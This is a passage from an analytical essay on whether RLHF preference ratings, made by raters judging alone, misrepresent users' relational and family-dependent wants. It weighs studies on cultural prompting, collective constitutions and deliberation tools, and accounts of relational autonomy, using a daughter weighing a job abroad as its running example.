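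Under the evidence model, designers use raters to learn something they do not already know. This may be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or something about a community, such as whether its members would find a word offensive. Coyne places Anthropic's 2022 work here because Bai and colleagues let raters interpret "helpful" for themselves and did not select them for agreement. To learn about a community, Coyne recommends using a representative group of raters and recording what share took each side, not only the majority's verdict.

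The argument is strongest here, but it depends on what the ratings are evidence of. A rater from Lagos, working alone, can tell a developer what people there think a daughter owes her parents. A stranger's choice, however, is poor evidence of what a particular daughter wants, whether the stranger judges alone or with others.

When raters are treated as authorities, they have a say because of who they are, as jurors do. Coyne doubts that a lone rater could have this standing, but a randomly chosen, representative group might if the designers agree to accept its decisions. One of Coyne's examples is "jury learning", a system by Gordon and colleagues that lets a model's users decide which groups' judgments should count and in what proportion.

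A vote of this kind cannot misrepresent anyone's wants, because it is not a report of them. Critics could still object that a legislature usually debates before it votes, while raters never meet. But most democracies have citizens vote in secret to protect them from pressure, and a daughter who is afraid of her father would have good reason to want the same protection.

Coyne recommends choosing the role of ratings to suit the question. Where reasonable people keep disagreeing and no independent or social standard settles the matter, he recommends extension or authority and rules out using ratings as evidence. The job-abroad question looks like one of these, at least in places without a strong shared norm about daughters. A developer who followed this advice would not use ratings on that question as the argument supposes.

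Raters often can't tell which role they have. Coyne gives the example of OpenAI's instruction to check that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves a rater unsure whether to apply company policy, her own sense of these words or her community's. The resulting data will mix all three. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why raters often disagree. In *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues (2024) put agreement in the early projects at 63% to 77%, compared with the 50% expected from choosing between two answers at random.

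*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) reports newer agreement figures that look higher but may not be. A rater's own label matched the majority of three raters about 80% of the time for harmlessness and 77% for helpfulness. But the majority included the rater's own vote, and the paper excluded items on which all three raters differed. Agreement therefore could not fall much below 67%, and three people picking at random among three labels would reach about 71%. So the argument may be right about some clicks in a dataset and wrong about others, and nobody could tell which were which afterwards.

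When a model does the judging, as in Constitutional AI, the argument about solitary raters does not apply. Coyne treats the choice of principles as extension, because the designers' preferences shape it. The judging model then draws on its pretraining text to supply a kind of evidence about what the words in the principles mean. A critic of individualism would have to examine the principles and that text.

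### Alone, but not private

The argument's second step rests on a claim by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that most alignment methods assume preferences are "asocial", meaning independent of other people's preferences and of social norms. They think this assumption is reasonable for short exchanges that have little to do with the user's social life, such as a request for help with a maths problem. They say it is false in general, because the preferences and norms of the people around us shape what we prefer.

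They also use "asocial" in a different sense, for preferences about what is best for oneself and nobody else, but a private preference need not be selfish. The pairwise format doesn't make raters selfish either, since developers train the reward model on a rater's choice regardless of the reason for it.

The argument's second step also confuses being alone with having a private preference. A woman who wants the job only if her parents approve still has a relational want when she chooses between two answers alone. As in the earlier worked example, the developer only fails to learn the condition. The second step should therefore claim only that a judgment made alone about one pair of answers records the outcome of a relational want but not what the want depends on.

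Arzberger and colleagues describe the same loss more generally. They say a rating records neither the rater's situation nor her reasons. In their example, a rater asks the model for advice on stress and chooses a comforting reply over a practical one because she is under acute stress. The developer's algorithm treats this as a preference for comfort in every situation, and the model becomes worse at giving practical help. The example doesn't involve family or culture, so relational wants may be just one of many kinds of want that depend on conditions a click doesn't record. In that case, the problem isn't specific to interdependent people, although it may affect them more often.

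Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of social influence, and a critic can use this distinction to make a complaint specific to relational wants. Influence is instrumental when a person goes along with others for some further benefit, such as following a norm because it is convenient. It is constitutive when other people, or a norm, are part of what the person wants. Their examples of constitutive influence are a parent's concern for a child's wellbeing and a feminist's desire to uphold a norm of equality.

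If a daughter stays at home only to avoid a row, her parents' influence is instrumental. Their anger is a reason not to leave, like the price of the flight, and an ordinary private preference can take account of it. The argument needs cases of constitutive influence, such as a daughter who would take no pleasure in a job that her parents opposed. Her want cannot be described without mentioning theirs.

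An economist would reply that a utility function can include other people. Researchers have built recursive utility functions, which give weight to other people's utilities, and models in which preferences depend on social norms. The daughter and parents in the last section, who each felt half of the other's satisfaction, were a simple case. If so, developers who treat preferences as asocial are choosing to leave other people out, which the mathematics doesn't require.

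Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution, but they object that a recursive model still starts from preferences and does not represent the values and norms that produced them. It therefore cannot show whether those influences are appropriate, and many social norms are oppressive. Suppose a model correctly estimates that the woman gives great weight to her father's wishes. She might do so because she admires him or because he has bullied her for thirty years, but the weight is the same, so an assistant that served her preferences would give the same advice in both cases. The utilities do not show whether the assistant should serve the preferences she has under her father's influence or those she would have without it.

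If some relational wants come from oppression, that is a good reason not to treat satisfying preferences as the final goal. It is a weaker reason to think that ratings misrepresent relational wants, because it would apply even if developers recorded those wants perfectly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that preferences which change over time raise a similar problem. The point also counts somewhat against the structural critics, because an assistant that represented every relational want faithfully would sometimes help the oppressor.

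### Whose want it is

The evidence on interdependent selves and conditional choices suggests that some people's wants are relational, but it does not show how many people this is true of. Critics also tend to assume that a relational want is harder for one person to report than a private one, or that a report someone makes alone is less truly their own.

This seems wrong for a daughter under constitutive influence. If she says "I want to stay" and means that she wants what her family wants, she has reported her own want. It moves her to act, and she may fully endorse it. It came from other people, but so did the American student's wish for a career of her own, which she learned from parents, teachers and films. If wants with a social origin didn't count as a person's own, few wants would. So what an interdependent person reports wanting now, given what she believes about her family, is as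 much her own want as anyone else's is theirs.

Research that sets culture against personal preference can miss relational wants. *Whose Norms?* (2026) concerns cases where cultural expectations and a user's personal preferences both matter but may conflict, and it cites the work on interdependent selves as background. The contrast fits the daughter who wants to go and is afraid of a row. It fits less well when the family's expectation is part of what the daughter wants, because counting that expectation only as "culture" would leave out some of her own preferences.

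Some reported preferences may still be less a person's own than they appear. Li notes that people's preferences can adapt to constrained circumstances and no longer reflect what those people would want with better information or more freedom. For example, a woman who grew up expecting never to leave her town may not want to go abroad. But adaptation can distort private preferences too. A man who has never been able to afford travel may have lost interest in it without consulting anybody.

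Arzberger and colleagues add that people are often unaware of what they value in a particular situation until they reflect on it or discuss it. If so, the woman might better understand what she wants after talking to her parents than after quickly choosing between two paragraphs. Whom she talked to would matter a good deal, because a friend who has emigrated might help her clarify her wishes, while an angry father might only teach her what she is allowed to say.

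So many wants can be relational without causing much trouble for ratings people give alone. The exceptions are the joint and circular wants described earlier, where nobody has a complete want to report yet.

### The missing experiment

Researchers could test whether training misrepresents people with relational wants. They could train one copy of a model on ratings that people made alone, and another on ratings that families reached together or that recorded what each choice depended on. If the argument is right, the second copy should give better advice to people like the woman with the job offer. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

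*Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) compares "individual-level" models of people's preferences, trained separately for each participant (30 in one dataset and 80 in another), with "group-level" models trained on everyone. Because the group-level models pool answers that people gave separately, the comparison tests whether to combine people's preferences, not whether to ask people together.

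Moral judgments provide indirect evidence. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that people's judgments shift a great deal when a close relationship involves care or loyalty, for example when somebody breaks a law for a parent rather than a stranger. Many language models' judgments shift less, or inconsistently. Some of the stronger models' judgments did reflect loyalty where there was a clear duty of care, as in a scenario about intervening in a sibling's rehabilitation.

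Models give too little weight to close relationships, as the argument would lead one to expect. But the people in the study presumably made their judgments individually, and their answers still reflected the relationships because the scenarios described them. If so, individual judgments can reflect relationships when the question supplies the context, and the models' weakness must come from somewhere else, perhaps the scenarios developers use in training or a later step.

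The same research suggests another possible cause. When a scenario included an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down, changing other details shifted people's judgments a lot but the models' judgments hardly at all. The researchers think this probably reflects training that rewards models for following instructions. An assistant might treat a user's stated wish much like a command, so that "I really want this job" would outweigh a later sentence about her parents. This is speculation, but researchers could test it by reversing which of the two the message states firmly.

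Other evidence comes from comparing models before and after training. Chua and colleagues cite Wang and others (2024), who found that multilingual models may answer from an English-speaking cultural point of view even when asked in other languages, and that this tendency can grow after RLHF-style training. Chua and colleagues attribute it partly to using a single reward target that favours one outlook. But these comparisons cannot separate the effect of pooling ratings from the effects of who the raters were, what guidelines they followed and having each person judge alone.

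*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* gives a more specific explanation for individualist advice, which is that raters "may rate autonomy-affirming responses as more helpful" because most of them come from English-speaking, individualist societies. Jeripity Venkata lists this as one of three plausible mechanisms and tests none of them. This explanation would also support the sampling claim, since raters from other societies might choose differently while still judging alone.

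A good experiment would need a third copy of the model, trained on the ratings of people who judged alone but could write down what their choice depended on. If this copy did as well as the one trained on families' joint ratings, the problem would be the answer format, not asking people separately. The researchers would also need a way to tell which advice was better. If they asked strangers to rate it individually, the test would use the disputed method. They could instead ask the daughters and their parents some months later how the decision had turned out, but this would be slower and more expensive.

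### Whether obligations are preferences

Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, argue that "relational obligations are not preferences". They define a preference as something a user would choose if asked, and a relational obligation as something a system produces through its design, often without anyone choosing it. They conclude that training on preferences cannot represent relational ethics at all. If they are right, better ways of collecting ratings would not solve the problem.

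Pasandi and Pasandi discuss what companies owe the users of the companion chatbots they design. Their main case is Replika, which its maker, Luka, marketed as a friend. In February 2023, after an order from the Italian data protection authority, Luka removed the chatbot's romantic features without warning, and many users reported grief. Pasandi and Pasandi argue that a company which designs a product to create attachment owes its users notice and support before it changes the product's personality. A daughter's duty to her parents is different, since no company created it. But a critic could apply the general point to her and argue that the woman may owe her parents care even if she would rather not give it, and even if they would rather not need it.

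The distinction is sound, but their conclusion does not follow from it. A rater can prefer an answer because it respects an obligation, for example when the other answer helps someone break a promise. The reward models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested usually scored actions that followed a social norm higher than actions that broke one, even though nobody had stated the norm.

Logicians have also expressed duties through rankings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention versions of deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, that are written in terms of preference. In one common approach, an act is obligatory if it happens in all the best-ranked situations open to a person, where situations are ranked by how good or right they are, not by how much anybody wants them. A developer could collect something similar by asking raters which answer takes better account of what the woman owes her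 parents, and separately asking what she would enjoy.

A ranking of this kind would still not show that raters are entitled to decide what she owes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of asking users whether they would enjoy a model that could write copyrighted short stories. Most might say yes, and a developer could measure that enjoyment accurately, but this would not weaken the writers' claim to their work. Similarly, any claim the woman's parents have on her does not depend on how many raters like the answer "talk to your parents first".

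Pasandi and Pasandi's objection about time is stronger. Raters judge single answers, but attachment to a chatbot builds up over months, so no pair of replies captures it. Showing raters long conversations might help a little, but most would never see enough of one to notice a user becoming dependent. Family ties can also change gradually. A rater could reasonably approve one suggestion that a daughter put herself first, but a hundred over several years might lead her to call home less often, even if none of them looked wrong on its own. Pasandi and Pasandi want companies to assess these effects separately, alongside the usual training on individual answers.

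## Ways to represent relational wants, and their limits

Developers can change how an assistant treats the woman with the job offer without knowing exactly where its individualism comes from. The easiest change is to add a hidden instruction telling the model which country its user lives in. Developers could also take more ambitious steps, such as involving her parents, consulting groups of citizens, or rethinking what an assistant is for.

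### Steering by country

Researchers call the hidden instruction cultural prompting. It addresses the sampling claim by asking the model to answer like, say, an Iranian instead of an American, but it doesn't address the structural claim, because a country's average still comes from people who answered a survey individually.

Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, tried it on eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with prompts for China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. Under each prompt, each model answered a 24-question survey by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede 50 times. The survey turns a population's answers into six scores, one of them for individualism. The researchers added up the gaps between the model's six scores and the country's real ones, and counted a total below about 90 points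 as a strong match.

When no country was named, five of the eight models came closest to the United States. Naming one brought seven of the eight closer to their targets overall. DeepSeek-V3.1's total distance from the six countries fell 24%, from 1,037 to 792 points (the paper gives 31%, dividing the change by the smaller number). But Llama 3.1 moved away from the named country for five of the six countries. Its distance from France rose from 82 points to 189. When prompted for France, all eight models ended up closer to the United States, and no model ever matched China strongly.

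Some of the models' errors look like caricature. When models were prompted for Japan, their answers gave free time so little importance that their indulgence score fell below Japan's real one. Answers for India and China expressed the most national pride, which moved another of their scores away from the survey data. These results are better evidence of stereotyping than the advice audit's result for Japan, which depended on faulty survey values.

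*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025) compared naming a country in the prompt with changing the prompt's language, for the United States and China only. Naming China in an English prompt cut six models' combined distance from China by 30%, while asking in Chinese without naming China cut the distance by 15%. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 came reasonably close to China under some prompts, but GPT-5 and both DeepSeek models never did in either language.

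The totals are less exact than they look. When no country was named, DeepSeek-V3 was 97 points from the United States in the eight-model study and 69 in the six-model one. Both studies recentre the scores using the models' own results, so a model's distance from a country depends partly on which other models and prompts the study included.

Since wording matters so much, Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, had a program search for it. One language model proposes instructions, and the program tries each on the target model. It keeps the instructions that bring the model's answers to the ten cultural-map questions closest to those of real countries. The researchers tuned the instructions on four fifths of the countries and tested them on the rest. These are the average distances on the map, where lower is better:

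| Model | No country named | "You are a citizen of…" | Tuned instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The tuned instruction performed best for four of the five models. Tone alone can't explain the gain, because the same instruction has to move a model's answers toward Jordan in one case and Sweden in another, so the model must be drawing on something it has learned about each country. We can't tell from ten multiple-choice answers whether that is knowledge or a stereotype that is right on average. Eren and colleagues warn that a model with a better position on the map may not behave better in open-ended conversation.

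*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* went further and retrained two of the models it tested. The researchers divided people in the United States, China and Slovakia into 63 groups by country, sex, age and education, then had each model answer, as a member of each group, how important God was in that person's life. For each of the two models, they picked the five groups whose real answers the model matched worst and retrained it on those groups' answers to non-religious questions.

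Bielik, a Polish model, had done worst on five groups of Americans, and retraining reduced its distance from them by an average of 17%. Qwen, a Chinese model, had done worst on five groups of Chinese people, and its distance from them rose by 14%. Retraining also worsened Bielik's fit to Chinese groups by 50% on average, and its five worst-served groups were now all older Chinese people. It had pushed Bielik's answers up the scale for most groups, which suited Americans and Slovaks but not the Chinese, over half of whom give God the lowest score.

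The researchers take Bielik's improvement on a question left out of the training as a sign that it had learned something general about Americans, but a habit of choosing higher numbers would produce much the same pattern. The training also treated each group's most common answer as the correct one, which teaches a model to answer as if everyone in a group gave that answer. These findings concern one survey question and two fairly small models.

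Even a model that fit a country's population perfectly would reveal little about one daughter. The same paper cites Hu and Collier, who found that traits such as sex, age and education explain less than 10% of the variation in people's answers on most subjective tasks. A model given only the fact that the woman is Nigerian has to infer the rest from what it has learned about Nigerians.

### Asking the user about her family

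The assistant could ask her instead. This addresses the structural claim directly, because it recovers the condition that a rater's click leaves out. It also makes her nationality matter less. Suppose she writes that she will probably turn the job down. A few questions would go a long way toward telling apart the five reasons she might have:

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| If your parents sincerely told you to go, would you want to? | She wants their approval, or fears a row | She is worried about how they would manage, or feels a duty |
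| Would you enjoy the job if they minded but never said so? | She wants to go and is avoiding a row | Their approval is part of what she wants |
| If they were well looked after, would you still feel you should stay? | She feels a duty | She cares how they get on |
| Has the family agreed who will live near them? | She can report the plan | Perhaps nobody has a settled want yet |

The earlier invented example, in which raters' choices depended on how they imagined the parents, shows how much asking might help. An assistant that always said "take the job" would match the raters' choice 55% of the time. If it first asked what the parents thought, and advised talking to them whenever they were opposed, it would match 85% of the time. If half the women didn't know what their parents thought, the match rate would fall to 70%, and the most useful advice for those women would be to find out.

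This only helps if the model uses the answers. In the research on moral judgment discussed earlier, many models gave less weight to close relationships than people did, even when the scenario described those relationships. Training may also discourage models from asking. A rater who compares "What do your parents think?" with three paragraphs of advice could easily see the question as a failure to help.

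The assistant also gets only one side's account. A daughter may underestimate her father's willingness to let her go. Her answers also give a company private information about relatives who never agreed to share it. In the circular case, where each side's wish depends on the other's, asking only her cannot settle the matter, and the assistant can only suggest that someone speak first.

### Judgments made together

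In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for an AI and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, the public's principles reduced social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, while the model's score on a general knowledge test stayed within 0.1% of the original.

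Despite the project's name, participants read short statements and voted on them separately, much as raters do, without deliberating. The project therefore addresses the sampling claim, as wider rater pools do, but only for one country. Its advantage over ratings is that people voted on the rules themselves, so a participant could have proposed that an assistant should ask about a user's family before giving advice.

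The "Habermas machine" comes closer to a joint judgment. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built it at Google DeepMind and described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that people can reach legitimate agreement by exchanging reasons on fair terms. Each member of a small group in Britain wrote an opinion on a public question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several statements for the group, and a reward model predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule used these predictions to pick a statement, which the system then revised in response to the members' criticisms.

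Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups' views tended to move closer together. Unlike a single click, the method captures what people will accept after their objections have shaped the text. But it still predicts each person's ranking separately and then combines the rankings by vote, so it is more an improved use of preference models than an alternative to them.

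The participants were also strangers discussing public policy. A daughter's wish to go abroad may depend on her father's wishes, but probably not on those of four strangers. Markus and Kitayama's account of interdependent people is consistent with this. Strangers could usefully debate what grown children usually owe their parents, but they could not say what her family wants or whether her brother is willing to stay instead.

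A family could in principle use the machine itself. It would probably work well for the siblings who only wanted to live in the same city, since a draft that said so would please them both. It might not work well for the woman with the job offer. Writing in private protects a person in a large group, but in a family of three, everyone would know whose wish it was if a draft mentioned emigrating. Her parents would also have two votes to her one.

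Tessler and Bakker have since co-written *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which argues that preference orderings have trouble representing collective goods.

### Replacing preferences with norms for a role

In 2024, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, whose criticism of preferences supplied much of the structural argument, proposed that developers should instead align an AI system with norms suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant. The people the system affects should negotiate and agree on those norms. A developer would then ask what a good adviser does for someone whose decision involves her family, rather than which answer the woman prefers. People might agree, for example, that an adviser should find out what the relatives want without pretending that their wishes are hers.

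This approach answers the structural claim by dropping the assumption that ratings report wants. The sampling claim still applies, because somebody has to decide who takes part in the negotiation. The woman's parents never use the assistant, but its advice affects them, so they seem to have a claim to be heard.

*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2025) models these norms as expectations about which functions each kind of relationship should serve and which it should avoid. The functions are care (helping according to need, without keeping count), transaction (fair exchange), hierarchy (coordination under legitimate authority) and mating. Friends owe each other care and usually avoid keeping count of favors. A boss and an employee combine hierarchy with transaction, and most people think their relationship should exclude mating.

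An assistant's proper behaviour therefore depends on its role. Earp and colleagues imagine a chatbot that refuses to talk about a user's loneliness, which would seem a fault in a wellness app but sensible focus in a maths tutor. By the same reasoning, a career coach could fairly concentrate on the woman's salary and prospects, while an app sold as a friend should take some interest in her parents.

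The model applies to her relationship with the assistant, not with her parents, though its vocabulary could help there too. Her parents may expect her to look after them, to obey them, or to repay what they spent on her education. These are expectations of care, hierarchy and transaction respectively, and she could reasonably accept one and reject another.

Earp and colleagues note that the model describes people's expectations and does not show that the expectations are right. In an American sample, those expectations predicted moral judgments better than genetic relatedness or closeness did. The researchers expect other societies to differ. In a Chinese farming village, for instance, neighbours may look after one another without keeping track of favours, while people in a city apartment block may not.

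Roles also suit some parties better than others. An assistant is always provided by a company. Earp and colleagues compare this to parents hiring a nanny, except that the parents care about the child for its own sake, whereas a company may mainly want the user to keep coming back. A norm of friendship that encourages a lonely emigrant to rely on an app could benefit the company and lead her to call home less.

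*Full-Stack Alignment* goes further into what a system should record about a person. Edelman and colleagues object that preference data mix values with impulse, addiction and social pressure. They also object to written constitutions as developers now use them, because plain text doesn't specify what a value is or how values support one another.

They propose "thick models of value", borrowing "thick" from philosophers and anthropologists, who use it for descriptions that include meaning and context. Such a model would distinguish lasting values from passing urges, and would record, for example, that someone values health in order to be there for her children. For the woman, it might store "she wants to live near her parents because looking after them is part of the life she admires". An assistant could apply that to a later offer in a town an hour away, where a record that she once chose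 "stay" would be little help.

Edelman and colleagues describe these models as "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples, so nobody can yet compare them with ordinary ratings on family advice. The models also need a test for which influences count as distortion. The paper suggests asking whether a person would endorse a change in her values after further reflection and deliberation. That is sensible, but a daughter might reach one conclusion alone and another after a weekend with her parents, and the test does not settle which should count. A system that classed all family influence as pressure would again assume the private self that the structural critics object to.

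### Ubuntu and Confucian accounts of the person

Some traditions would reject the idea that the daughter has a complete self that her family then influences. Earp and colleagues mention Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy which holds that networks of relationships make someone a person. The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti defended a strong version of a related view in *Person and Community in African Traditional Thought* (1984). He argued that people become full persons only over time, by taking part in the life of a community and meeting its obligations.

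On that view, looking after her parents is one of the ways the woman becomes who she is, so if she stays, she isn't trading part of herself for their comfort. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye thought Menkiti went too far. In his account of Akan thought, people are communal by nature, but they also have reason and a moral sense of their own, which they can use to question what the community expects.

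Confucian role ethics starts from particular relationships, above all those within the family. Earp and colleagues quote Henry Rosemont and Roger Ames, two American interpreters of the tradition, who describe it as "living one's family roles to maximum effect". For Rosemont, a person is the sum of the roles she lives, as daughter, sister, friend and colleague, with no self apart from them. The *Analects*, the collection of sayings attributed to Confucius, offers advice on the woman's problem. It tells people not to travel far while their parents are alive, and to have a definite destination if they do travel.

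The saying allows her to go. Under the one before it, children may gently remonstrate with their parents, while remaining respectful if the parents do not listen. So a Confucian adviser would not simply tell her to obey. He might well tell her to explain where she is going and why, and to make sure her parents can reach her.

Neither tradition gives developers much reason to let a machine supply these relationships. Earp and colleagues report doubts among writers on Ubuntu about whether an AI can take part in the networks that make people persons, and a Confucian worry that an agent without real feeling could disrupt family and social harmony. An assistant can respect both concerns by directing her back to her parents. The traditions also don't support assuming that all Africans follow Ubuntu or that all Chinese people follow Confucianism. A developer who wrote "the user is Chinese, so apply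 Confucian ethics" would still be stereotyping, even with better sources.

### Family pressure and human rights

The main objection to all these remedies is that giving weight to relational wants can strengthen people who already have power over the user. Differences between countries give this worry some support. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, note that 91% of New Zealanders in the World Values Survey say it is never justified for a man to beat his wife, compared with 23% of people in Tajikistan. An assistant tuned to match local averages as closely as possible would reproduce that difference.

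Zhou and colleagues tested whether models that answer less like WEIRD countries also conflict more with human rights. They gave World Values Survey questions to five models, then had GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM judge whether each answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of three regional charters. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of the judges agreed. In a hand-checked sample of 150 answers, the judges were right 91% of the time. The table shows how strongly each model's resemblance to countries tracked whether those countries were Western, and the percentage of its answers that violated each document:

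| Model | Western lean (correlation) | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian charter | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

The paper concludes that less WEIRD models are 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights. This describes BLOOM and Qwen compared with GPT-4 under the Universal Declaration, but not the table as a whole. GPT-3.5, which the paper ranks as the most WEIRD model, violated the Universal Declaration almost exactly as often as Qwen, and it violated all three regional charters more often than BLOOM did. The differences are also small. The percentages appear to be based on roughly 350 answers, so the gap between BLOOM and GPT-4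 would be about 13 answers.

Some of the answers counted as violations were not endorsements. One was that opposition candidates are prevented from running "fairly often", which is a claim about a country's elections. Others do bear on family pressure. GPT-3.5 and BLOOM agreed that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is, and GPT-3.5 and Qwen agreed that men should be the ones to provide for the family. GPT-3.5, the most Western model, therefore shared some of the attitudes that critics fear from the others. The evidence supports checking any culturally adjusted model for answers like these, but it does not establish a general trade-off between diversity and rights.

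Human rights are also a less individualist standard than the objection implies. The Universal Declaration gives everyone the right to leave their country. The African Charter lists duties as well as rights, including the duty to respect one's parents at all times and to support them if they are in need. The woman could honour both documents by taking the job and sending money home, but her parents could not lock up her passport under either one.

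### Autonomy alone and in company

Some of the reasons for putting her own wishes first are practical. She will be the one living abroad or staying behind, and her parents can argue their side themselves, while the assistant may be the only adviser she can consult in private. Giving weight to relatives' distress also rewards the wrong behaviour, because parents who threatened and wept would count for more than parents who hid their disappointment. These arguments do not assume that the self is solitary.

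Philosophers who defend relational accounts of autonomy reply that people learn to govern their own lives through relationships, and that someone who defers to her family can be doing so freely, though they disagree about when. Andrea Westlund, in *Rethinking Relational Autonomy* (2009), asks whether a deferential person is prepared to answer for her choice when others question it. A daughter meets this test if she can say why her father's approval matters to her and takes criticism of that seriously, but not if she can only repeat that he said no.

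Marina Oshana, in *Personal Autonomy and Society* (1998), argues that autonomy also requires the right circumstances. On her view, a woman is not autonomous if other people control the important parts of her life, even with her sincere approval. John Christman objected that this denies autonomy to people who have thought hard and chosen a life of obedience, and so imposes one ideal of how to live.

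The disagreement affects what an assistant should ask. On Westlund's account, it needs to hear the woman's reasons, and on Oshana's it also needs to know what would happen if she went anyway. "They would be sad" and "they would take my passport" call for different advice, even from someone who thinks families should decide together. Asking what would happen seems worthwhile whichever philosopher is right, and it works best when she is alone. The question will still miss some of the women who most need it, because a daughter whose father reads her messages is unlikely to answer truthfully.
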